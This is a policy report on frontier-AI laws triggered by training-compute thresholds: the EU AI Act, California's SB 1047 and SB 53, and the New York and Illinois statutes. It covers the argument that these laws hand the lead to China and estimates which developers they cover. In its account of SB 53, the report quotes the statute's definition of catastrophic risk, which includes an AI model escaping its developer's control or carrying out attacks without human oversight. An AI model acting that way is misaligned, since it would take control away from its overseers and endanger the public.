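# Do Compute-Threshold Rules for Frontier AI Hinder Competitiveness Against China?

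## What do compute-triggered rules require, and what would count as losing ground to China?

Compute-triggered rules are laws that place duties on the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model once the model's training uses more than a set amount of computation, called the compute threshold. As of December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws. All four target frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The laws broadly require developers to assess whether a model could cause large-scale harm, document their safety measures and report serious incidents to a public authority.

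Opponents of compute-threshold laws say the laws slow American developers but not their Chinese rivals, and that the United States will therefore lose its lead in AI. Testing that claim requires specifying exactly what the laws demand and defining what counts as a lead.

### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) distinguish this total from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. Their example is the Nvidia A100, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second. One A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At the same speed, 10^25 FLOP would take about 1,000 A100s a year, and 10^26 FLOP would take about 10,000. Real training runs need more chips, since chips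 rarely work at top speed for long.

Outsiders who want to know a model's training compute usually estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Many recent models use only some of them for each piece of text, and the formula includes only these active parameters. Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training data. The formula multiplies by six because each active parameter takes part in about six operations per token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameter.

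Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just above the European threshold of 10^25 and about an eighth of the American threshold of 10^26. The estimate would be the same if the model had a trillion parameters in total, as long as only 100 billion were used for each token.

The laws count more computation than the formula, which covers only the main training run. California's definition adds any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes. The preamble to the EU's AI Act also counts the computation used to make synthetic training data. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators against counting so broadly, writing that fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to the total and 14 percent in the largest case they knew.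 Developers have since put far more computation into reinforcement learning, so a model can now cross a threshold well after its main run has ended.

### Why legislators chose compute

Compute-triggered rules use training compute as a rough proxy for a model's danger because a developer can calculate it in advance. Nobody can measure the danger itself before the model exists, and measuring it afterwards is slow and open to dispute. The AI Act relies on providers knowing beforehand that a model will cross the threshold. According to *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they can know this because training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing resources up front. California's statute similarly makes a company a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using more than 10^26 operations.

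Compute also tracks how much a developer spends, so a firm that cannot afford a very large training run never reaches the threshold. This spares start-ups and universities without a list of exemptions. California's legislature included this aim in the findings of its law, where it describes tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Heim and Koessler add that cloud companies can verify how much computation a customer has used, and that developers have a reason not to evade the threshold by training with less compute, because they will generally get a weaker model.

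Training compute is only a rough proxy for risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler partly agree, because better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation each year, so a fixed threshold can miss models as capable as those it once caught. Growth in spending has the opposite effect, pushing more models over the threshold. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, a rate that takes it from 10^25 to 10^26 in about 20 months. They would use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, not to decide what developers must do about them.

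The EU and California both provide for revisiting their compute thresholds. The European Commission can amend its threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them.

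### The four laws

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold into American policy. The order required companies to notify the federal government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, report how they protected the models' parameters from theft, and share the results of tests in which experts try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. States then adopted the same threshold. The table lists the rules as of December 2026.

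| Law | Trigger | Revenue test | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | Notify the Commission within two weeks; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; maintain cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement 2 August 2026 |
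| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Heavier duties above $500 million in the preceding year | All covered developers: report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | As in California, with incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
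| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | As in New York, with a yearly filing; large developers also undergo a yearly independent audit | As in New York | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |

The EU AI Act has two tiers of duties. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, whether or not the model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk, which adds the duties in *Article 55*. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model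 below the threshold as one with systemic risk.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its best-known effect, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, was to postpone the duties on "high-risk" systems, meaning AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. The package did not change the threshold. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to it. A week later the Commission gained its enforcement powers. It can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission reports that its AI Office was already holding technical talks with providers in the preceding year, and that most of them had signed a voluntary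 code of practice that shows how to comply.

California's SB 53 is the template for the other two states' laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The AI model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

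A large frontier developer, meaning one that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and has more than $500 million in annual revenue, must publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits these risks. It must also send the state's emergency services office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. Developers may black out trade secrets. They can meet the duty to report on a new model with a model card, the technical document that many companies already release with new models, if the card contains the required information.

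The revenue test covers the preceding calendar year and includes affiliates' revenue, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as a large developer, while an independent start-up that has raised billions and sold almost nothing does not. The start-up must still publish a basic report on each model and report critical incidents, but the civil penalties in all three states apply only to large frontier developers.

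Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The amendment added California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

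Illinois went further than either, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies it as the first state to require an independent audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may have no financial stake in the developer and must see the unredacted documents. The auditor examines internal controls and reports on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, but the statute does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

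The sequence of state laws gives some support to opponents' common worry that each state will add to the last one's requirements. In just over nine months, the deadline for incident reports fell from 15 days to 72 hours, the maximum penalty for repeat violations tripled, and an audit requirement was added. New York's amendment is evidence against a steady tightening, since it moved a stricter law closer to California's. The three states also share definitions, so one framework and one model report can largely serve all of them.

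Penalties differ far more between Europe and America than among the states. The two European ceilings, €15 million and 3 percent of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the ceiling is €300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states, so only a European fine could affect a leading developer's budget.

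### Approval before release

The four laws require disclosure, testing and reporting, but none requires a developer to obtain approval before releasing a model. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes California's approach as letting companies design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check the companies' claims. According to the report, the approach is meant to produce evidence for later policy.

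Four provisions come closer to a permit than the rest. New York and Illinois forbid a large frontier developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement registers companies rather than licensing models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the statement to list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact persons, and Illinois uses nearly the same list. New York's list includes nothing about how a model behaves, the statute sets no test that a model could fail, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day.

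The European provider also only has to notify the Commission and does not have to wait for an answer. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary, and under *Article 101* it may fine a provider that refuses. A recall would hurt a developer badly, but it is an intervention in a particular case and does not make every new model wait for review.

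All three state laws require a large developer to follow its own framework, and this is the provision most likely to delay a release. A company that promises not to deploy a model above some level of risk until certain safeguards are in place must keep that promise or face a penalty. But the company decides how strict the promise is, and can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

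Any delay from these laws must therefore come from the work of testing and writing reports, commitments the company has chosen, or a European order against a specific model. Under a licensing regime, by contrast, a regulator's backlog alone could cause months of delay.

### What losing ground would mean

"Competitiveness" has at least three meanings in this debate, and a country can gain on one while losing on another. The first is the capability gap, meaning how many months earlier the best American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. Most talk of a "lead" refers to this gap. The second is market share, the portion of the world's users, revenue or downloads that go to a country's models. A slightly weaker model may take share from a better one if it costs much less or if anyone can download and run it. The third is adoption, meaning how widely businesses and public bodies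 use AI, whoever built it. Economic and military gains depend heavily on adoption, and a country with the best models could still be slow to use them.

Compute-triggered rules impose duties on companies that train models, so their most direct effect, if they have one, would be on the capability gap. They could delay releases or divert money from research. Market share could suffer if developers withheld models from some places or if open release became legally riskier. Any effect on adoption would be less direct. A hospital or bank that only uses a frontier model has no duties under the three state laws, which would affect it only through higher prices or fewer models to choose from. Europe's rules for high-risk systems do apply to such users, but compute does not trigger them.

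A compute-triggered rule would make the United States lose its lead only if four conditions all held. The first is that the rule binds the leading developers, because a law that affects only firms well behind the frontier cannot slow progress at the frontier. This condition is the easiest for opponents of the rules to show, since the thresholds are designed to cover the top developers. However, few firms are above the threshold, and counting them depends on training figures that companies seldom publish. A rule could also affect a firm it does not bind, if the firm kept its training below 10^26 FLOP to avoid the rule and accepted a weaker model as a result.

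The rule must also add enough expense or delay to slow those developers. California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so requiring them to continue adds less than the full expense of that work. They would no longer be free to stop, however, which could matter if competition tightened. Delay deserves more attention than spending, because rivals months apart in capability can lose ground if every release is a few weeks late, while compliance spending has to be very large before it displaces a training run.

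A compute-threshold rule can cause developers to lose ground to China only if it burdens their Chinese rivals less. An equal burden leaves the gap roughly unchanged. Whether the burden is equal depends on how far American and European law reaches foreign companies, whether authorities can enforce it against them, and what the Chinese government requires of its own developers. A Chinese company outside the reach of SB 53 may still face heavier requirements at home.

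The effect must also be large compared with other things that affect the gap, including access to advanced chips, capital, skilled researchers and the copying of American models' abilities. If a rule binds the leaders, slows them and spares their rivals, it hinders American competitiveness to some degree, and opponents are right to count that as a harm. But it hands over the lead only if the harm is big enough to change who is ahead. A rule that delayed each American release by two weeks would do real harm, but it would not change who is ahead if a shortage of chips were holding Chinese developers back by many months.

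## Who says the rules hand the lead to China, and what has the argument achieved?

The claim that regulation would make the United States lose its technological lead over China is older than compute thresholds. *Regulate or Compete?*, published by Navigating AI Risks, recounts that Mark Zuckerberg told Congress during a hearing on privacy rules that American companies would fall behind Chinese competitors unless they had room to innovate in fields such as facial recognition. In 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta, warned that antitrust bills would undermine American leadership in technology. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied the argument to AI, saying that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

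Opponents used the argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California bill with a compute threshold, and again in 2025 against SB 53, the state's second attempt.

### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. In its final form the bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it also covered modified versions of those models if a third party spent $10 million or more on them.

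A covered developer would have had to take reasonable care that its model did not cause or enable "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a highly damaging cyberattack. That meant testing the model for dangerous abilities, writing a safety protocol and hiring an outside auditor. The developer would also have needed a way to shut down any model it directly controlled. The state attorney general would have received the company's safety plans and could have held it liable if its model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

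Reasonable care is the ordinary standard in negligence law, under which a court asks what a sensible person in the same position would have done. That standard would have made developers answerable for whether their precautions were good enough, whereas disclosure duties like those in SB 53 only require them to publish their precautions and follow them.

The fines were also larger. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz pointed out in a letter to Wiener (a16z, 2024) that they could reach 10 percent of the cost of a model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. If that compute cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

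### Who invoked China against it

Investors made the argument most bluntly. In its letter to Wiener of 2 August 2024, a16z said that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models, which made this "the worst time" to introduce unproven burdens. The firm had a stake in the outcome because its funds held investments in nearly 100 AI developers. One of its partners had already called the bill "almost an asymmetric warfare against ourselves", arguing that America's adversaries were not slowing down (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*).

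Vinod Khosla, whose firm Khosla Ventures had invested in OpenAI, wrote in an op-ed on the firm's website that more advanced AI in China's hands was a much larger risk than "the small probabilities of sentient AI". But SB 1047 was mostly about people using AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, which doesn't require the AI to be sentient.

OpenAI brought up China to argue for federal rather than state regulation. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August that a federal framework, unlike a "patchwork of state laws", would help the country "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China" (OpenAI, 2024). Kwon also praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which used the same 10^26 threshold as SB 1047, so his letter is poor evidence that compute thresholds themselves help China.

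Several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill too. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, warned of "a pernicious impact on U.S. competitiveness in AI" in a letter of 7 August published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), but did not name China. On 15 August she and seven colleagues asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. The passage quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) is about open-source software, whose developers cannot fully control what users do with it.

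Four days later, Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, another of the eight, brought up China in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They wrote that the United States led China in AI but that its lead was "by no means guaranteed". The point takes up two sentences near the end of the letter, which is mostly about the immature science of safety testing, the value of open-source models and the authority of Congress. At the end of the month, CCIA (2024) cited Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, among the policymakers who saw a risk to American competitiveness.

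Other opponents did not mention China. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which eight trade and policy groups signed, cited Europe as a cautionary example. Meta complained that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations" on open-source developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Still, the China argument was common enough by July for Fortune (2024) to list a Chinese lead among the consequences opponents predicted.

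Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made the most specific prediction. He said that if SB 1047 passed, open-source models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), three of the top six open models on a ranking Stoica helped devise were already Chinese.

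Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones even though SB 1047 failed. The bill might have made matters worse for American developers if it had passed.

### What supporters replied

Supporters of SB 1047 put more effort into rebutting the claim that companies would leave California than into answering the argument about China. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, told Lofgren that the duties applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it trained its models, so relocating would not exempt it. He recalled that opponents had wrongly predicted a similar exodus over the state's privacy law. He also stressed that the bill required no license or advance approval, and that the largest developers had already promised to do the testing, both to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul.

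Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, made many of the same points. In *Setting the Record Straight*, he quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley scholar of Silicon Valley, who expected the region to survive a "small burden of compliance".

These replies answer the relocation argument well but the China argument less well, because the bill would not have applied to a Chinese laboratory that did no business in California.

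Supporters argued that the bill would help national security. PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported that Wiener made this case in answer to OpenAI, adding that the company had not criticized any of the bill's provisions and that Congress had failed to act. Payment Expert's *CA Senator defends ‘highly reasonable’ SB 1047 AI bill against OpenAI concerns* (2024) reported that Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had led the Pentagon's AI center, endorsed the bill on security grounds.

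### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and did not mention China in his reasons. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He argued that this could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it lacked a basis in evidence about how AI systems were developing.

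Newsom did raise competitiveness in the message, in softer terms. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". In May he had told an AI symposium that overregulation could put the state in "a perilous position", according to The Markup. But he rejected the conclusion OpenAI drew from the China argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also disagreed with those who saw no role for the state in matters of national security.

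Many supporters of SB 1047 did not believe Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argued that Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a bill that also covered smaller models. He suggested instead that Newsom feared the effect on industry, had been won over by lobbyists, or was thinking of running for president. Newsom had warned of a "chilling effect" weeks earlier, which fits the first explanation. That fear could have included worry about China, but nothing Newsom put on record shows that it did. Lofgren welcomed the veto on grounds other than China, arguing in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* that AI rules should be based on empirical data and come from Washington.

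### SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office. One of its three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025. Wiener presented SB 53 as a way to turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law.

SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold but left out most of what opponents had attacked. It contains no duty of reasonable care, no shutdown requirement and no special liability for the harm a model causes. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Legislators removed an audit requirement from the bill in September 2025. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

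The parts that survived are close to what the bill's congressional critics had said they could accept. In an August 2024 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections and the plan for a public computing cluster, and called the public reporting requirements a positive change. All three have counterparts in SB 53.

OpenAI raised China again while SB 53 was before the legislature, though it did not name the bill. Its chief of global affairs wrote to Newsom on 11 August that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors with inconsistent standards (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement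 with a federal agency.

With this request, OpenAI offered the European code's duties as a substitute for California's. It would have had little reason to do so if those duties were enough to end America's lead. Lehane described the code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering, and OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code. The code helps companies comply with a law whose threshold is a tenth of California's. SB 53 as enacted meets a small part of the request by letting the state accept reports made under an equivalent federal standard in place of its own incident reports.

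Anthropic, which had offered to support SB 1047 only if Wiener amended it, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The Chamber of Progress, which had signed the 2024 letter urging a veto, lobbied against SB 53. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto, and this time he used competitiveness as a reason to regulate. He said at the signing announcement that California had shown it could protect the public while its AI industry thrived, and his office again pointed out that the state had 32 of the top 50 AI companies.

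### Six versions of the argument

"The rules help China" covers at least six different claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

The simplest argument is that compliance takes money away from research. NetChoice and its co-signers predicted "burdensome compliance costs", and a16z expected start-ups to pay for expensive outside lawyers. Neither gave an estimate. Gandhi, on the other side, called the expected cost "relatively low" but also gave no number.

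Opponents also claimed that companies would retreat from places that regulated them, but the past cases they cited do not fit the claim about China very well. a16z cited Tesla's move to Texas and Apple's new campus in North Carolina. Both moves kept the work in the United States, so they bear on California's prosperity and not on the race with China. The firm also noted that Apple and Meta had held AI products back from Europe. According to the article it cited, Apple did so because of the EU's competition law for large technology platforms, which has no compute threshold. Meta's decision, which Lofgren also cited, is more relevant because it shows that a developer may withhold a model from a place whose rules it finds unpredictable. American companies would lose some market share by doing so, but the model would still exist and the capability gap would be the same.

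The claim about delay had more substance, because opponents could point to particular provisions. a16z objected that SB 1047 required a developer to have a working shutdown mechanism before it began training, even though the developer might not yet know whether the law would cover the model. Lofgren added that there were no standardized tests for showing that a model could not cause critical harm. Either problem could delay a company by weeks, especially if it feared a lawsuit, but no opponent estimated how many. SB 53 requires neither the shutdown mechanism nor the tests. By 2025 Lehane was relying on an analogy, asking Newsom to imagine the Space Race with California's aerospace industry held back by regulation.

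OpenAI's preferred version of the argument was an objection to fifty states each writing their own rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* raised the same objection. OpenAI also made it to the White House in March 2025, in comments on the administration's planned AI Action Plan. The company proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government, partly to offset the advantage it expected China to gain if American firms had to comply with burdensome state laws. Anthropic's submission that month focused instead on federal testing of models and export controls for chips.

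In 2024 no state had enacted a compute-triggered rule, so a patchwork of state rules was still a forecast. Three states have now enacted one, which makes the objection more serious, although their shared definitions limit the duplication. The objection supports having one national rule, but it does not show that a national rule with the same duties would do any harm.

Harm to start-ups was the most common theme and the one supported with the most figures. More than 130 founders signed a letter from the start-up investor Y Combinator warning that vague language in the bill could "kill California tech". a16z argued that young AI companies routinely spent more than $100 million on training. It added that at least three models already exceeded the bill's threshold of 3 × 10^25 FLOP for fine-tuned models, up from none 16 months earlier, and that the number covered would probably triple within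 a year.

The count does not support the conclusion. The three models were Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4, none of them from a small company. The threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations also applied to the compute used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered, but a16z counted models by their full training compute.

Midha made a different mistake. He argued that as algorithms improved, models would need far less than 10^26 FLOP to match the best systems of the day, so the threshold would soon cover many small developers. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because a small developer that needs less computation stays further below the threshold.

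a16z had a stronger case about modified models. It noted that under the July 2024 text, anyone who altered a covered model in any way could fall under the law, however little they spent. The $10 million spending minimum resolved that problem, but the broader complaint that regulation hurts start-ups continued. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of driving a wave of state regulation that was damaging them.

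Even where start-ups do suffer, opponents who say this helps China would also have to show that the companies harmed would otherwise have advanced the frontier, or that they depended on open models that larger developers would stop releasing. Lofgren and Meta made the second argument, saying that developers would hold back open models if they risked liability for other people's misuse. SB 53 does not impose that liability.

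Finally, opponents saw the bill as a first step toward heavier rules. Midha predicted that other states would copy California. a16z pointed to a clause that would have let a new state agency redefine which models the law covered from 2027, with almost no limits on its discretion. NetChoice quoted an EU official who welcomed the bill as a way to bring California into line with Europe. The forecast has partly come true, since New York and Illinois followed California with somewhat stricter laws. But both laws were based on SB 53, and neither included SB 1047's liability or shutdown provisions.

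### What the argument changed

The August 2024 amendments mostly addressed objections unrelated to China. Wiener's original plan included a Frontier Model Division to oversee developers. Anthropic asked him to remove it, The Markup reported, and he replaced it with a board inside an existing agency. Founders complained that they could go to jail over their safety certifications, and he dropped the penalty of perjury. The bill had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which a16z called hopelessly vague, and the amended version required reasonable care instead. Wiener credited the open-source community with several of the earlier changes.

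No comparable evidence links the China argument to any provision of SB 1047 or SB 53. The argument may still have had an effect, by making it easier for Democrats to oppose a safety bill from their own party or by adding to Newsom's general worry about the industry. But the people who invoked China nearly always raised liability, open source or federal authority in the same letter, and those objections were all common among opponents who never mentioned China. The public record is therefore not enough to separate the influence of one argument from the others. Together, the opponents defeated SB 1047 and got a much lighter law in its place.

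The argument's influence on policy is easier to see in Washington. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. The order describes the United States as racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI, and cites the patchwork of state laws and its burden on start-ups as a reason to act. Congress has been harder to persuade. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill.

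States kept working on AI legislation despite the order. In February 2026 Wiener proposed SB 53 as a model for a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). New York completed its own version in March, and in July Illinois added the audit requirement that California's legislators had removed.

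## How many developers do the thresholds cover?

The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP probably covers five companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. All five have annual revenue above $500 million, so they would also count as large frontier developers. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers at least a dozen developers. Both counts are based on outside estimates, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

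### Models and companies

The fullest public count comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development. Its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 entries from 12 developers. OpenAI made eight of the models, Google six and Anthropic five. Meta, xAI, Inflection, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu made two each. Nvidia, ByteDance, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco made one each.

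The number is certainly higher now, because the list leaves out more than a year of releases. Epoch also named 22 models that it believed were below the threshold but could not rule out.

Only two models on the list are above 10^26. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, though it thought Opus 4's true figure could be anywhere from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. A later Epoch summary lists Grok 4, also from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26.

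When a developer discloses a model's size and training data, or the chips it used and for how long, Epoch calculates the compute from those figures. Otherwise it often estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to the scores of models whose compute is known. When Epoch tried this on models with known figures, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

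Other entries are even less precise. In its wider database, Epoch AI treats a "confident" figure as accurate within a factor of 3, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of 30. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, could easily be above the American threshold. Eight of the 33 models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no figure. Epoch included them because of their performance and their developers' computing power.

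Deciding which computation to count is also a problem. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, the main training run made up 90 to 99 percent of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. Other work now accounts for much more of the compute, so a model near a threshold could be above or below it depending on what its developer counts.

### Anthropic's disclosure

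The best new evidence comes from the developer Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

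That error is to be expected from a method that works backwards from test scores. If a developer finds a more efficient way to train, its model scores as well as a larger one, so the method overestimates its size. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes the low figures to rapid progress in algorithms.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the link between the size of the main training run and a model's capabilities. On Anthropic's internal capabilities index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, even though GPT-4.5 had the better result from its main run. California counts reinforcement learning toward its threshold, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that Anthropic's disclosure counts it too. Most of the year's Claude models would therefore also be below the legal threshold.

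A threshold of 10^26 operations can miss some of the most capable models in the world. SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a model report for a Claude model below that threshold, however capable the model is.

Anthropic probably remains covered, because training one model with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue would then subject it to the heavier duties for that model, some of which apply even if the model is never released.

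Kaplan said "most", so his statement doesn't rule out such a model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, being above 10^26. He thought Opus 5.5 probably was too, but he is an outsider and was guessing about the models' compute.

A rival that matched Anthropic's smaller models without ever starting a training run above 10^26 would have no obligations under the three state laws. That is a serious gap in a safety law, but it weakens the case that the laws hinder competitiveness, because they apply to fewer American models than either their supporters or their opponents had reason to think.

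### Who is a large frontier developer?

The table lists the American developers on Epoch's list that clearly pass the revenue test. The last column is a judgment from public evidence.

| Developer | Models above 10^25 FLOP, mid-2025 | Highest estimate by Epoch | Large frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 2 | About 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, released later) | Yes |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4, speculative) | Very probably |
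| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Probably |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Probably |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, preliminary) | Probably |
| Nvidia | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | No public sign |

The evidence that the thresholds cover OpenAI, Google and Meta is indirect. Epoch AI lists them, Anthropic and xAI (which it now calls SpaceXAI) as the leading AI developers whose use of computing power it tracks. xAI passed 10^26 in early 2025, and at least one of the other three has probably started a run of that size since. This isn't certain, because Anthropic's disclosure shows that a company with enormous computing power may still keep most of its training runs small. Microsoft also has the revenue and the hardware, but none of its models are on Epoch's list.

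The revenue test currently excludes none of the five. It matters more for companies that may cross the compute threshold later. Legislators raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million while considering SB 53, and the California State Assembly analysis of the bill lists the increase among changes made in response to opponents. A start-up with $300 million in sales is therefore exempt from the heavier duties it would have had under the earlier text.

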